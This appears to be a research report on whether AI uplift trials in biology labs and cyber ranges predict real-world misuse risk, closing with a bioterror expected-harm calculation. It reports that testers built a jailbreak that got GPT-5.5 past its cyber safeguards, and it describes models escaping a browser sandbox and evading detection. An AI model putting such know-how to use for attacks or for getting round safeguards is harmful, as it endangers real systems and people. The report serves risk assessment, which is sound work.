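*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gave a more favourable result for AI, but had only ten participants. All were Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. Their task was to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which took about three days.

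On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. This is weak evidence because four successes shared out at random would give the AI group at least three about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the reported totals were four and three. (The study's description of the second attempts implies a total of two for the control group, which would leave a wider gap.)

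Experts also helped participants who got stuck, including those without AI, so the trial did not fully isolate the model's contribution. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to distinguish the groups well. In the eight-week trial, by contrast, the core tasks were so hard that almost everyone failed. A useful trial needs a task that few people can complete unaided but that becomes feasible with a realistic amount of help, and it is hard to know in advance which tasks qualify.

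Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that uplift trials should aim for statistical significance, because participants vary so much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather divide the work into parts, have each person attempt every part even after failing an earlier one, and record where the model helps or misleads. In their preparatory sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT with video and audio repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

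Observations like this can explain why people succeed or fail, but a company deciding whether a model crosses a capability threshold also needs to know how much the model changes the chance of success. The company could not tell from a few detailed case histories whether the model doubles that chance or leaves it unchanged.

### Why the results diverge

The ratio of assisted to unassisted performance falls from 5.4 on the Virology Capabilities Test to about 2.5 in Anthropic's planning trial and 0.8 for the core laboratory tasks. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, because the trials used different people and measured different things. The computer-based study found a large effect and the eight-week trial did not, but better models cannot explain this difference because both studies used models of the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.

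One explanation is that the models gave bad advice. SecureBio and RAND researchers reviewed the conversations and notebooks from the eight-week trial to find out why so few people had assembled the DNA correctly. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method. They could do this entirely at a computer, so the models should have been well suited to helping them.

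In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI models who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many of them had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people went into their final attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

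On the original count, 12 of 56 people (21%) succeeded at the practical work. With the corrected count, the success rate could be as high as 41%. Of the 48 people who requested materials but did not succeed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were with the equipment.

The trial's organisers chose the models partly for their high scores on a benchmark about assembling DNA. Those scores did not predict how well the models would help beginners with the computer-based part of the same kind of work, so the prediction from test scores weakens even before the laboratory stage.

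Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find greater uplift. Their analysis supports that expectation for choosing materials and methods, but a model's right answer to an old question does not show that a person would follow it, or what would happen if they did. More than half of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

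The AI group may also have benefited less because participants had trouble getting good answers from the models. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. Some hardly used the models. The AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between weeks two and eight, while people without access became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

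However, Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is evidence against lack of use as the explanation, but it is not conclusive, because struggling participants may ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit. Longer conversations would also help little if the questions were poor.

A more recent test suggests that AI models can fail to apply what they have learned. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents 20 sets of real laboratory records and asked them to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The test is small, and Gamow Labs, the start-up that produced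 it, ran each agent only once per task. If the result holds more widely, how much a model helps in the laboratory will depend heavily on whether the user knows enough to give the hint.

The trial's eight weeks may have been too short for beginners to turn their progress through the steps into finished work, in which case the trial understated the models' benefit. But if models mainly help people learn faster, beginners without them may catch up if given more time. The Los Alamos results fit this possibility, since the reported gap narrowed from two people to one after a second attempt. With so few participants, though, that could easily have been chance.

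### How much does tacit knowledge matter?

A model that answers questions well may not make someone good at laboratory work. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into writing. Participants in both groups of the eight-week trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some techniques better from a demonstration than from text, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging their health by eye.

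Chan and colleagues conclude from the laboratory studies that tacit knowledge and physical execution are still substantial barriers. SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this argument often groups together skills that take very different lengths of time to learn. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to follow a protocol reliably takes weeks to months, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience.

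They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students, some still at school, enter the iGEM engineering biology competition each year.

These figures show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but most of them had teachers, working equipment and colleagues who could correct their mistakes. An attacker working secretly might have none of these. What people managed without a teacher in the eight-week trial is more relevant evidence.

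Some of this evidence supports Jia and colleagues. Few participants could measure liquids accurately at first, so the organisers relaxed the standard for moving on, but about 80% eventually met the original standard. More than half of the control group learned to grow human cells, which experts had expected to be difficult because it depends heavily on tacit skill. The results for assembling DNA and producing the virus were much worse, though poor planning caused many of the DNA failures.

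The disagreement is therefore partly about which skills an attacker would need. Better models could remove much of the barrier if basic techniques and a correct plan are enough, but much less of it if an attacker would also have to recognise and fix unfamiliar failures. The eight-week trial cannot show which is true, because its virus was easier to make than a dangerous one and nobody had to complete the whole process.

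Automation could make manual skill less important. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions that let a laboratory robot assemble DNA correctly. This removes some of the handwork, but an attacker would need access to the equipment and would still have to notice when something went wrong.

### Are beginners the right people to study?

One objection to the laboratory trials is that they studied beginners, the people furthest from being able to cause harm. Someone with several years of training already knows how to handle equipment, and can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. On this view, AI models could make trained people dangerous well before they made beginners dangerous, and a trial with beginners would not detect that risk.

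Chan and colleagues expect the benefit of using a model to vary with experience. People with university training in biology may gain more than beginners because they can make better use of the answers. Specialists in a neighbouring field could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself would gain mostly speed and help with problems. A state programme might improve little in relative terms, but even a small gain could matter if it already has the staff, data and equipment to act on it.

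There is little evidence for this pattern. In OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, access to the model raised biology experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In later planning trials by Anthropic, biologists with PhDs did better with its models than with the internet alone, though Anthropic did not consider even their best plans fully workable. These results show that expertise does not prevent uplift on written tasks. No published trial seems to have tested whether the same is true of laboratory work.

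Working scientists' experience gives some reason for caution about how far the planning results apply in the laboratory. Hall's September 2026 article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report from Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. But the finding concerns ordinary research, and scientists already competent at their experiments may gain less from AI than someone trying an unfamiliar one.

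Righetti accepts that the eight-week trial addresses only one threat model. Writing for METR, he calls on researchers to start piloting expert trials now because they will be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define when a team is trying to make something new than when it is following an established procedure. These trials would also need closer oversight, since helping experts solve a dangerous problem would create a risk.

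He still thinks the beginners' results are evidence about other threats, because models' scores in different areas of biology tend to rise together. But this argument depends on test scores predicting laboratory performance, which the trial called into question. A trial with beginners is most useful for assessing CB-1, Anthropic's threat model for people with basic technical backgrounds, and of little use for assessing CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams making new weapons.

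### Trials that finish after their models are outdated

Four new leading models came out during the eight-week trial. Participants could use two of them, but GPT-5 arrived on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, too late to affect most of the work. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, companies had released even newer models.

In his METR article, Righetti agrees that companies cannot run a trial like this before every release. They may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it, and a team of four spent more than a year preparing and running this trial. He proposes running separate trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the faster written tests are still a good guide. Each trial could cover several models, since most of the cost is fixed once people have been recruited.

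The eight-week trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. He thinks a shortage of people who can organise such trials is a greater obstacle than money.

Running trials after release makes sense only if a company can still act on the results, which rules out models with published weights. Righetti also wants companies to prepare safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because filters can take months to develop.

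Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a formula fitted to earlier human trials to estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores between trials. Researchers would run another trial when the estimate passed a set limit. This could save time, but there are far too few laboratory trials to fit such a formula reliably. The formula might also fail when a new model improves at something the benchmarks do not measure, such as explaining a technique to a confused beginner.

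Tests that look more like laboratory work might predict uplift better. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that use raw experimental data. Older tests often use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which can leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous results that scientists deal with every day. But the new tasks involve no human user.

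Righetti warns that trials, by contrast, can underestimate how much a model could help. Participants may be slow to learn how to use it, and other developers may later build tools that make it more useful. An attacker could have months to practise and could switch to a better model when one appeared. But an attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, which the trial provided. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences.

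The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's predictions. They also thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift.

No completed laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026, although Active Site has said it intends to repeat its study. The best laboratory evidence is therefore more than a year old, and at least some of the mistakes that held participants back no longer appear in the models' advice. A finding of little uplift in mid-2025 is therefore weak evidence that today's models would give little uplift.

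## Do simulated attacks predict attacks on real, defended systems?

Cyber tests can come much closer to a real attack than biology tests can, because a model can break into a copy of a real browser or an imitation of a whole company network without harming anyone. But most of these tests have no defenders, whereas companies use staff and software to detect intruders and shut them out. The most striking results of 2026 come from systems that nobody was defending.

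### What each kind of test leaves out

Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the goal is to retrieve a secret string. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

A real attacker cannot be sure that a network has a way in, whereas anyone attempting a puzzle knows it has a solution. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) adds that puzzles poorly represent the monitoring a real intruder would face.

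Cyber ranges and tests on real software fill some of these gaps and leave others.

| Test | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | A clear measure of one skill | Combining skills, and doubt about whether a flaw exists |
| Range with a planted route | A whole attack across several machines | Defenders, getting in from outside, and doubt about whether a route exists |
| Range without a planted route | A search for a route that nobody prepared | Defenders, and the clutter of a network that people have used for years |
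| Real software in a lab | Flaws in products that people use today | The network around the product, and sometimes its normal protections |
| Defensive search of real systems | The code and settings of real organisations | Any attempt to exploit the flaws without being noticed |

Success on one kind of test does not guarantee success on another. A range covers a whole attack on an invented network, while a test on a real browser may cover only one step of an attack. A model that is very good at finding flaws in browsers could still fail to navigate a large network.

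### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI planted attack routes in its first two cyber ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps. It gets standard hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computer systems that control physical machinery.

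The table shows how often each model completed a whole attack. The later range, Zero Energy, has no planted attack route. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covers GPT-5.5's first results, and AISI reported slightly better results in May.

| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | None |
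| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | April | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
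| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

A small improvement in reliability at each step can double the number of long attacks a model completes. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had the same independent chance of success, a model with a 96.3% chance per step would finish 30% of its attacks, and a model with a 98.4% chance would finish 60%.

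With only ten attempts per version, luck can also affect the results. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least as large as 3 successes against 6 would occur about 37% of the time. The average number of steps completed is a steadier measure. In April it was 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The early failures on Cooling Tower don't show whether the models could attack industrial controls. Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing part of the range before reaching those controls, and The Decoder reported the same of GPT-5.5.

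AISI concluded from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### What Zero Energy tested

Zero Energy was AISI's attempt at a more realistic network. The institute consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, when developing it and other harder ranges. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network whose designers had considered likely threats and put its security design through a review.

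One of the main objections to earlier ranges is that a planted route can contain hints that a real network would not, because someone had to make sure that a solution existed. Zero Energy has no planted route, which answers this objection. AISI found that the two Astra models identified attack paths in it that nobody had intended them to find.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's only unfinished run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

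These attacks were easier than an attack by an ordinary user on a real company would be, because nobody was defending the network, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a set-up error had given the models extra access at the start.

How much the set-up error matters depends on whether the models needed that access. If every successful route relied on it, the network might have withstood the attacks had it been set up correctly. If the models could have reached the same point another way, the error only saved them time. AISI could find out by repeating the runs with the error fixed. Even a route that relied on the extra access would be relevant to some real attacks, since intruders often start with a stolen password or a dishonest employee's account.

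The tests ran without the refusals and filters that ordinary users of the public model face, so those users would need a jailbreak to achieve the same results. The Decoder reported that AISI's testers took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Astra refuses more reliably than its predecessor, so the six hours for GPT-5.5 can't be used as an estimate for Astra.

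The number of runs also overstates how much evidence there is. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time on Zero Energy under the same conditions. But all twelve runs used the same network. A hundred more runs on it would make that estimate more precise, but AISI would need to test more networks to learn how the model would do against different software and mistakes.

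### A perfect score on known flaws

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra mainly on real software. The public benchmark ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model gets the flawed version of V8, a short description and the official fix, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack.

Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest level of reasoning OpenAI tested. The model had five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earned full marks, so the score does not mean that every attempt succeeded.

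OpenAI also thinks memory may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given. It then recalled a different flaw that researchers had disclosed later, and used that one to take control of the target. This success was poor evidence that Astra could exploit an unfamiliar flaw.

According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on OpenAI's replacement test, which uses 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. The article treats the gap between 100% and 39% as a measure of how much weaker the model is on recent flaws.

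Part of that distance may come from the scoring. OpenAI describes results on the newer test as rates of full code execution, without the partial credit available on ExploitBench. With 20 flaws, the share exploited at least once would have to be a multiple of 5%, so 39.0% is probably an average over repeated attempts. If Astra had a 39% chance on every attempt at every flaw, it would exploit this many within five attempts:

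1 − 0.61⁵ = 92%

The true figure is probably lower, because a model tends to solve some flaws every time and others never. Still, the drop from 100% to 39% does not show that three fifths of the original score came from memory.

Other tests make memory a less likely explanation for Astra's overall improvement, because they included flaws that nobody had reported, and Astra could not have remembered published attacks on those. On an internal set of 22 challenges in which all but one of the flaws were previously unknown, Astra succeeded on 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. During the replacement test, Astra found and used two more unknown flaws.

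ExploitGym, a larger benchmark with 869 known flaws, gives no credit for exploiting a flaw other than the intended one, which helped Astra on ExploitBench. A model has to gain control of the target, and an AI judge then checks that it used the intended flaw. Astra scored 42.4%, according to noze, though the model might still remember some of the flaws.

### Attacking a real browser and operating system

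In all these benchmarks, someone has chosen the flaw or at least prepared a small target. OpenAI also gave Astra widely used products with strong protections, including a browser and the core of an operating system, and asked it to find its own way to break in. Experts monitored the work for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, copies of the model that can work in parallel.

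After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that stops a web page from controlling the computer. The experts then discovered that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

If OpenAI had stopped at 29 hours, it would have had a dramatic result against a browser that ordinary people do not use. The later success is much stronger evidence. It also suggests that the protections missing from that browser were an obstacle but couldn't stop Astra, since it could reuse what it had already learned. People noticed the problem and set the new goal, but they did not tell the model how to solve it.

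In less than 12 hours, Astra turned newly discovered flaws in the operating system into an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. An attacker would first need a way to run code on that machine, perhaps through a browser attack like the other one. OpenAI did not report that Astra combined the two attacks.

A person working alone could not easily reproduce these conditions. Running 64 subagents for 41 hours would be about 2,600 hours of agent work, although Astra may not have used all 64 the whole time. Someone with a much smaller budget might fail. OpenAI says it ran several evaluations of this kind but describes results for only two targets, so the success rate is unknown.

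Having the source code was probably a smaller advantage. Anyone can download the code of some major browsers and operating systems, and models can often manage without it. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's programs were written privately to keep them out of training data.

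### Do Irregular's results conflict with the Critical rating?

Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI and found a large improvement, but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Its main test, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, without planted flaws. Astra solved 86 (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that each solved challenge represents the compromise of a current, commonly used system under controlled conditions.

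| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The difficulty labels did not predict the results well. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. Its failure on all seven Elite challenges could therefore reflect something specific about those targets rather than a limit on how difficult a task it can handle.

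Seven challenges is also a small sample. A model with a 30% chance of solving each Elite challenge, equal to Astra's success rate at medium difficulty, would fail all seven about 8% of the time. Astra's failure on all seven is good evidence that it could not beat these targets reliably under Irregular's conditions, but weaker evidence that it would almost never succeed.

Astra averaged 52% on evasion, the ability to avoid detection, almost the same as its predecessor. It improved much more at keeping a long operation going. In a separate set of ten multi-stage attack scenarios, Irregular found that Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27%, and that it completed nine of the ten at least once.

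OpenAI, by contrast, reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The results differ partly because the targets were different. In one of Irregular's browser challenges, Astra ran its own code inside the browser, but the test had the content sandbox switched off. A real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox. In OpenAI's test, Astra escaped the sandbox, and eventually did so on the official release.

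Irregular also kept its tests off the public internet, while OpenAI allowed web access and large teams of subagents. Both companies withheld details that could help attackers, so outsiders cannot tell whether Irregular would have called OpenAI's browser "fully hardened".

These results are compatible, because a model that can break into some hardened systems may still fail against most others. OpenAI showed that Astra could break into two hardened products when given plenty of resources. Irregular measured how often Astra succeeded across a broad set of challenges, including a group on which it never succeeded.

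Irregular's results conflict with reading the Critical rating as proof that Astra can defeat any well-protected system. OpenAI had inferred from a small sample that Astra could succeed against "many" critical systems. In September, Irregular's results were a reason to doubt that inference, though its overall assessment was still that Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems".

The Zero Energy range came close to testing the other way to qualify as Critical, which is using new attack strategies to pursue a general goal. AISI said the result supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. The evidence came three months after OpenAI had made its decision. It strengthens the case for the rating, but neither the rating nor the range result establishes that Astra could stay hidden from a competent security team.

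### Searching the British government's own code

One field test used real systems instead of ones invented by evaluators. In June 2026, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* described a month of using leading AI models to search the British government's public code for flaws. The centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the government's technology department, ran weekly hackathons with nine government organisations and help from AISI specialists.

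The teams made 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could have let an outsider bypass a login, obtain data or run code on a government system. One weakness, in the automation behind a key digital service, could have let an outsider run code and perhaps steal the keys that the automation relied on. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses, and the centre found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

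The AI use cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. That figure excludes staff time and counts some problems that departments already understood and had protected against. The centre does not give the number of critical or previously unknown flaws, so readers cannot calculate the cost of finding a new and serious one.

Even so, the test supports the lab results in an important respect. Government code normally goes through extensive checks before publication, but models still found serious problems in public code that attackers can also read. Some of these problems involved connections between several services, which the centre says traditional scanning tools cannot trace.

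The exercise also showed why a count of flaws can exaggerate the danger. One team used a chain of six AI agents, each of which challenged the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent lowered the severity of a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place, which a test on an isolated program would have missed. People then had to check the findings, because the models could produce possible flaws much faster than staff could confirm them.

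The centre found that how teams used a model mattered more than which model they chose. With a well-designed process, many leading and near-leading models did about equally well at scanning code. If this also holds for attackers, restricting only the most capable model would prevent fewer attacks than a comparison of model scores suggests. But finding flaws in code is only part of an attack, and Zero Energy showed a very large difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on the whole task.

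AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a related two-week exercise in which the institute used models to look for mistakes in the settings of its own cloud systems. In both exercises, the people searching had permission and did not need to avoid detection. The exercises are good evidence that models can find weaknesses in real organisations, but they cannot show how often an attacker could use those weaknesses before someone intervened.

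### How detection changes the odds

An active defender can turn a nearly certain success into a likely failure. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and a model can complete every step on an undefended network. Now suppose that each step carries an independent 5% chance that defenders will notice and stop the attack. The chance of finishing is:

0.95³² = 19%

At 2% per step, the chance would be 52%, and at 10% it would be only 3%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published a per-step detection rate for Astra. In a real attack, detection at one step is also not independent of detection at the others. A defender who notices one suspicious action may look back and find earlier ones, and a model that has disabled the monitoring may go undetected for the rest of the attack.

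Defenders can cut a machine off from the network, change stolen passwords and fix the flaw the intruder used. The attacker may then have to start again against people who are expecting them. In a range without defenders, a model can spend hours making mistakes that defenders would notice and still get full credit.

Irregular's evasion score barely moved while most others rose, which is some reason to think this matters for Astra. If staying hidden is the hardest part of attacking a well-defended company, Astra's advantage there may be much smaller than on Zero Energy. However, the 52% comes from separate, narrow tasks and is not the chance of getting through a monitored network unnoticed.

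Testing without defenders could also understate a model's ability to avoid detection. AISI's ranges have given models no reason to be quiet, so a model that attacked noisily in a range may have been capable of a quieter attack. To measure this ability, evaluators would have to instruct the model to avoid detection and penalise it for setting off alarms. Quieter attacks might take longer or fail more often, but existing results cannot show by how much.

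Attacks can be cheap even when detection is likely. If 19% of attempts succeeded and each attempt cost $168 in computing, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, an attacker would spend less than $900 per success. A criminal who does not care which company they break into could try several, but this would not help someone who wants to attack one particular power station. Each failure could also expose the attacker's tools and accounts.

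Speed also favours the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run could start after staff went home and finish before midnight. Monitoring software may raise an alarm during that time, but the alarm helps only if a person or an automated system responds.

### Weak networks and late patches

Many real networks are easier targets than Zero Energy in other respects. They may have old software, forgotten accounts, staff who can be tricked into revealing passwords, and a security design that their owners have never reviewed. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that when test agents from several companies reached live systems during evaluations in summer 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

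Success on The Last Ones may therefore better indicate the danger to a poorly protected small business than failure on Irregular's Elite challenges does. In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

Patching known flaws removes many of these weaknesses. But publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. ExploitBench simulates this situation by giving the model both the flaw and its fix. A high score on recent flaws would suggest that attackers could soon threaten anyone who had not yet installed the update. The test does not include reaching a victim or getting past other protections.

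If a model can build an attack within a day, an organisation that takes two weeks to install a fix is exposed for most of that time. After Zero Energy, NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress had changed the risks for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that NCSC's advice included exposing fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours. A system that attackers cannot reach from outside is harder to attack even if it has an unknown flaw.

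Better models can also shorten this period of exposure, because defenders can use them to find flaws and write fixes. After OpenAI's browser and operating system tests, Astra wrote reports and patches for the flaws it had found, and OpenAI sent the findings to the products' maintainers. Once users install the fixes, those attacks should stop working. A test result can therefore become less relevant to real-world risk even if the model has not changed.

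Whether this helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on how quickly organisations can act. Software makers issued fixes at record rates during the summer of 2026, and by September there had been no comparable rise in attacks. But that month the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, and he expected AI-enabled attacks to grow. In the government hackathons, a model could find a flaw in minutes, but people still had to confirm it, decide how urgent it was and fit the repair into their existing work.

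### Testing against an opponent

UK AISI has intended to include defences in its tests since at least February 2025, when Ghanem's talk described ranges with defensive software. In April 2026 it announced plans for ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but in July it said its ranges still lacked active defenders and defensive tools. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than The Last Ones, but no team tried to stop the attack.

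A more direct test would run the same model on the same network with and without defenders, and tell the model that detection would end the attempt. The difference in success rates would measure how much the defenders helped. Evaluators would also need to vary the quality of the defence, because a single success rate would not describe all defended networks well. Astra might get past an overworked team that checks its alarms once a day but fail against a company with staff on duty all night.

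## How can a test result be turned into a probability of harm?

Evaluators measure what a model can do, and companies then rate the risk, but few published calculations connect the measurements to the ratings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that there is still little guidance on how to use test results in a wider risk model. The most detailed public attempt at such a calculation covers a single kind of biological attack, and most of its inputs come from sources other than AI tests.

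### The formula

Splitting the number of attempts into people and attempts per person gives a more detailed version of the expected-harm formula:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage from a success

Actors are people who are both able and willing to attack. An AI model can make more people able, tempt more of them to try, improve their chances or make a success more damaging. Safeguards then take away part of what the model adds:

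model's contribution = (1 − s) × (expected harm with the model − expected harm without it)

Here *s* is the share of the added harm that safeguards prevent. If an unrestricted model would add 1,000 deaths a year and *s* is 90%, the released model adds 100.

| Input | Where an estimate could come from |
|---|---|
| People with the skills and money | Education and wealth statistics, and trials of what such people can do |
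| People who would try | Case histories, crime and terrorism databases, threat intelligence |
| Chance of success without the model | The control group in an uplift trial, records of past plots |
| Chance of success with the model | The group with the model in the same trial, or a cyber range |
| Damage | Past epidemics, costs of past cyberattacks |
| Share of added harm that safeguards prevent | Jailbreak tests and monitoring, adjusted for other models a misuser could use |

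It is easy to count the same obstacle twice. If someone is counted as "able" because they could do the laboratory work, the difficulty of that work should not also lower their "chance of success".

### From a laboratory trial to deaths per year

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for GovAI, applies this approach to one threat model. In this model, a lone attacker, or a group of up to five people acting for no state or organisation, engineers a virus that causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The estimate excludes larger groups, state programmes and weapons that do not spread from person to person, so Righetti suggests treating it as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

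He then supposed that a future AI system had produced two test results. In a three-month randomised laboratory trial, it raised the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The control group had AI models no better than those of 2023. The system also helped graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scored at 7 out of 9. (Teams with only the internet had scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.)

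The table gives Righetti's central estimates. The figure after an arrow applies once a model has reached both results, with no safeguards in place. The last row is the product of the others.

| Input | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
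| Would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0003 → 0.010 |

For science graduates without the new AI system, the calculation is:

20 million × 1% × 26% = 52,000 people who could do it

52,000 × 0.03 per million = 0.0016 attacks a year

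(The report's results tables label the practical success rates as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses them as the share who succeed.)

Adding the three groups gives 0.0077 attacks a year without the AI system and 0.056 with it. Righetti estimated that about 20% of attacks would grow into an epidemic. He based this on three judgements of 40%, 50% and 80%, whose product is 16%, so rounding raised the estimate by a quarter. Multiplying the central estimates, with the 20% figure, gives a yearly chance of an epidemic that rises from 0.15% to 1.1%. Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from his ranges, and got almost the same answer, a rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%.

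The AI system also changes the largest group of expected attackers from biology PhDs to science graduates. PhDs account for about three quarters of expected attacks without the system, even though science graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to 1. Science graduates account for about 60% when the system is available.

Righetti's headline is 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. This implies an average death toll per epidemic of:

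12,000 ÷ (1.0% − 0.15%) = 1.4 million

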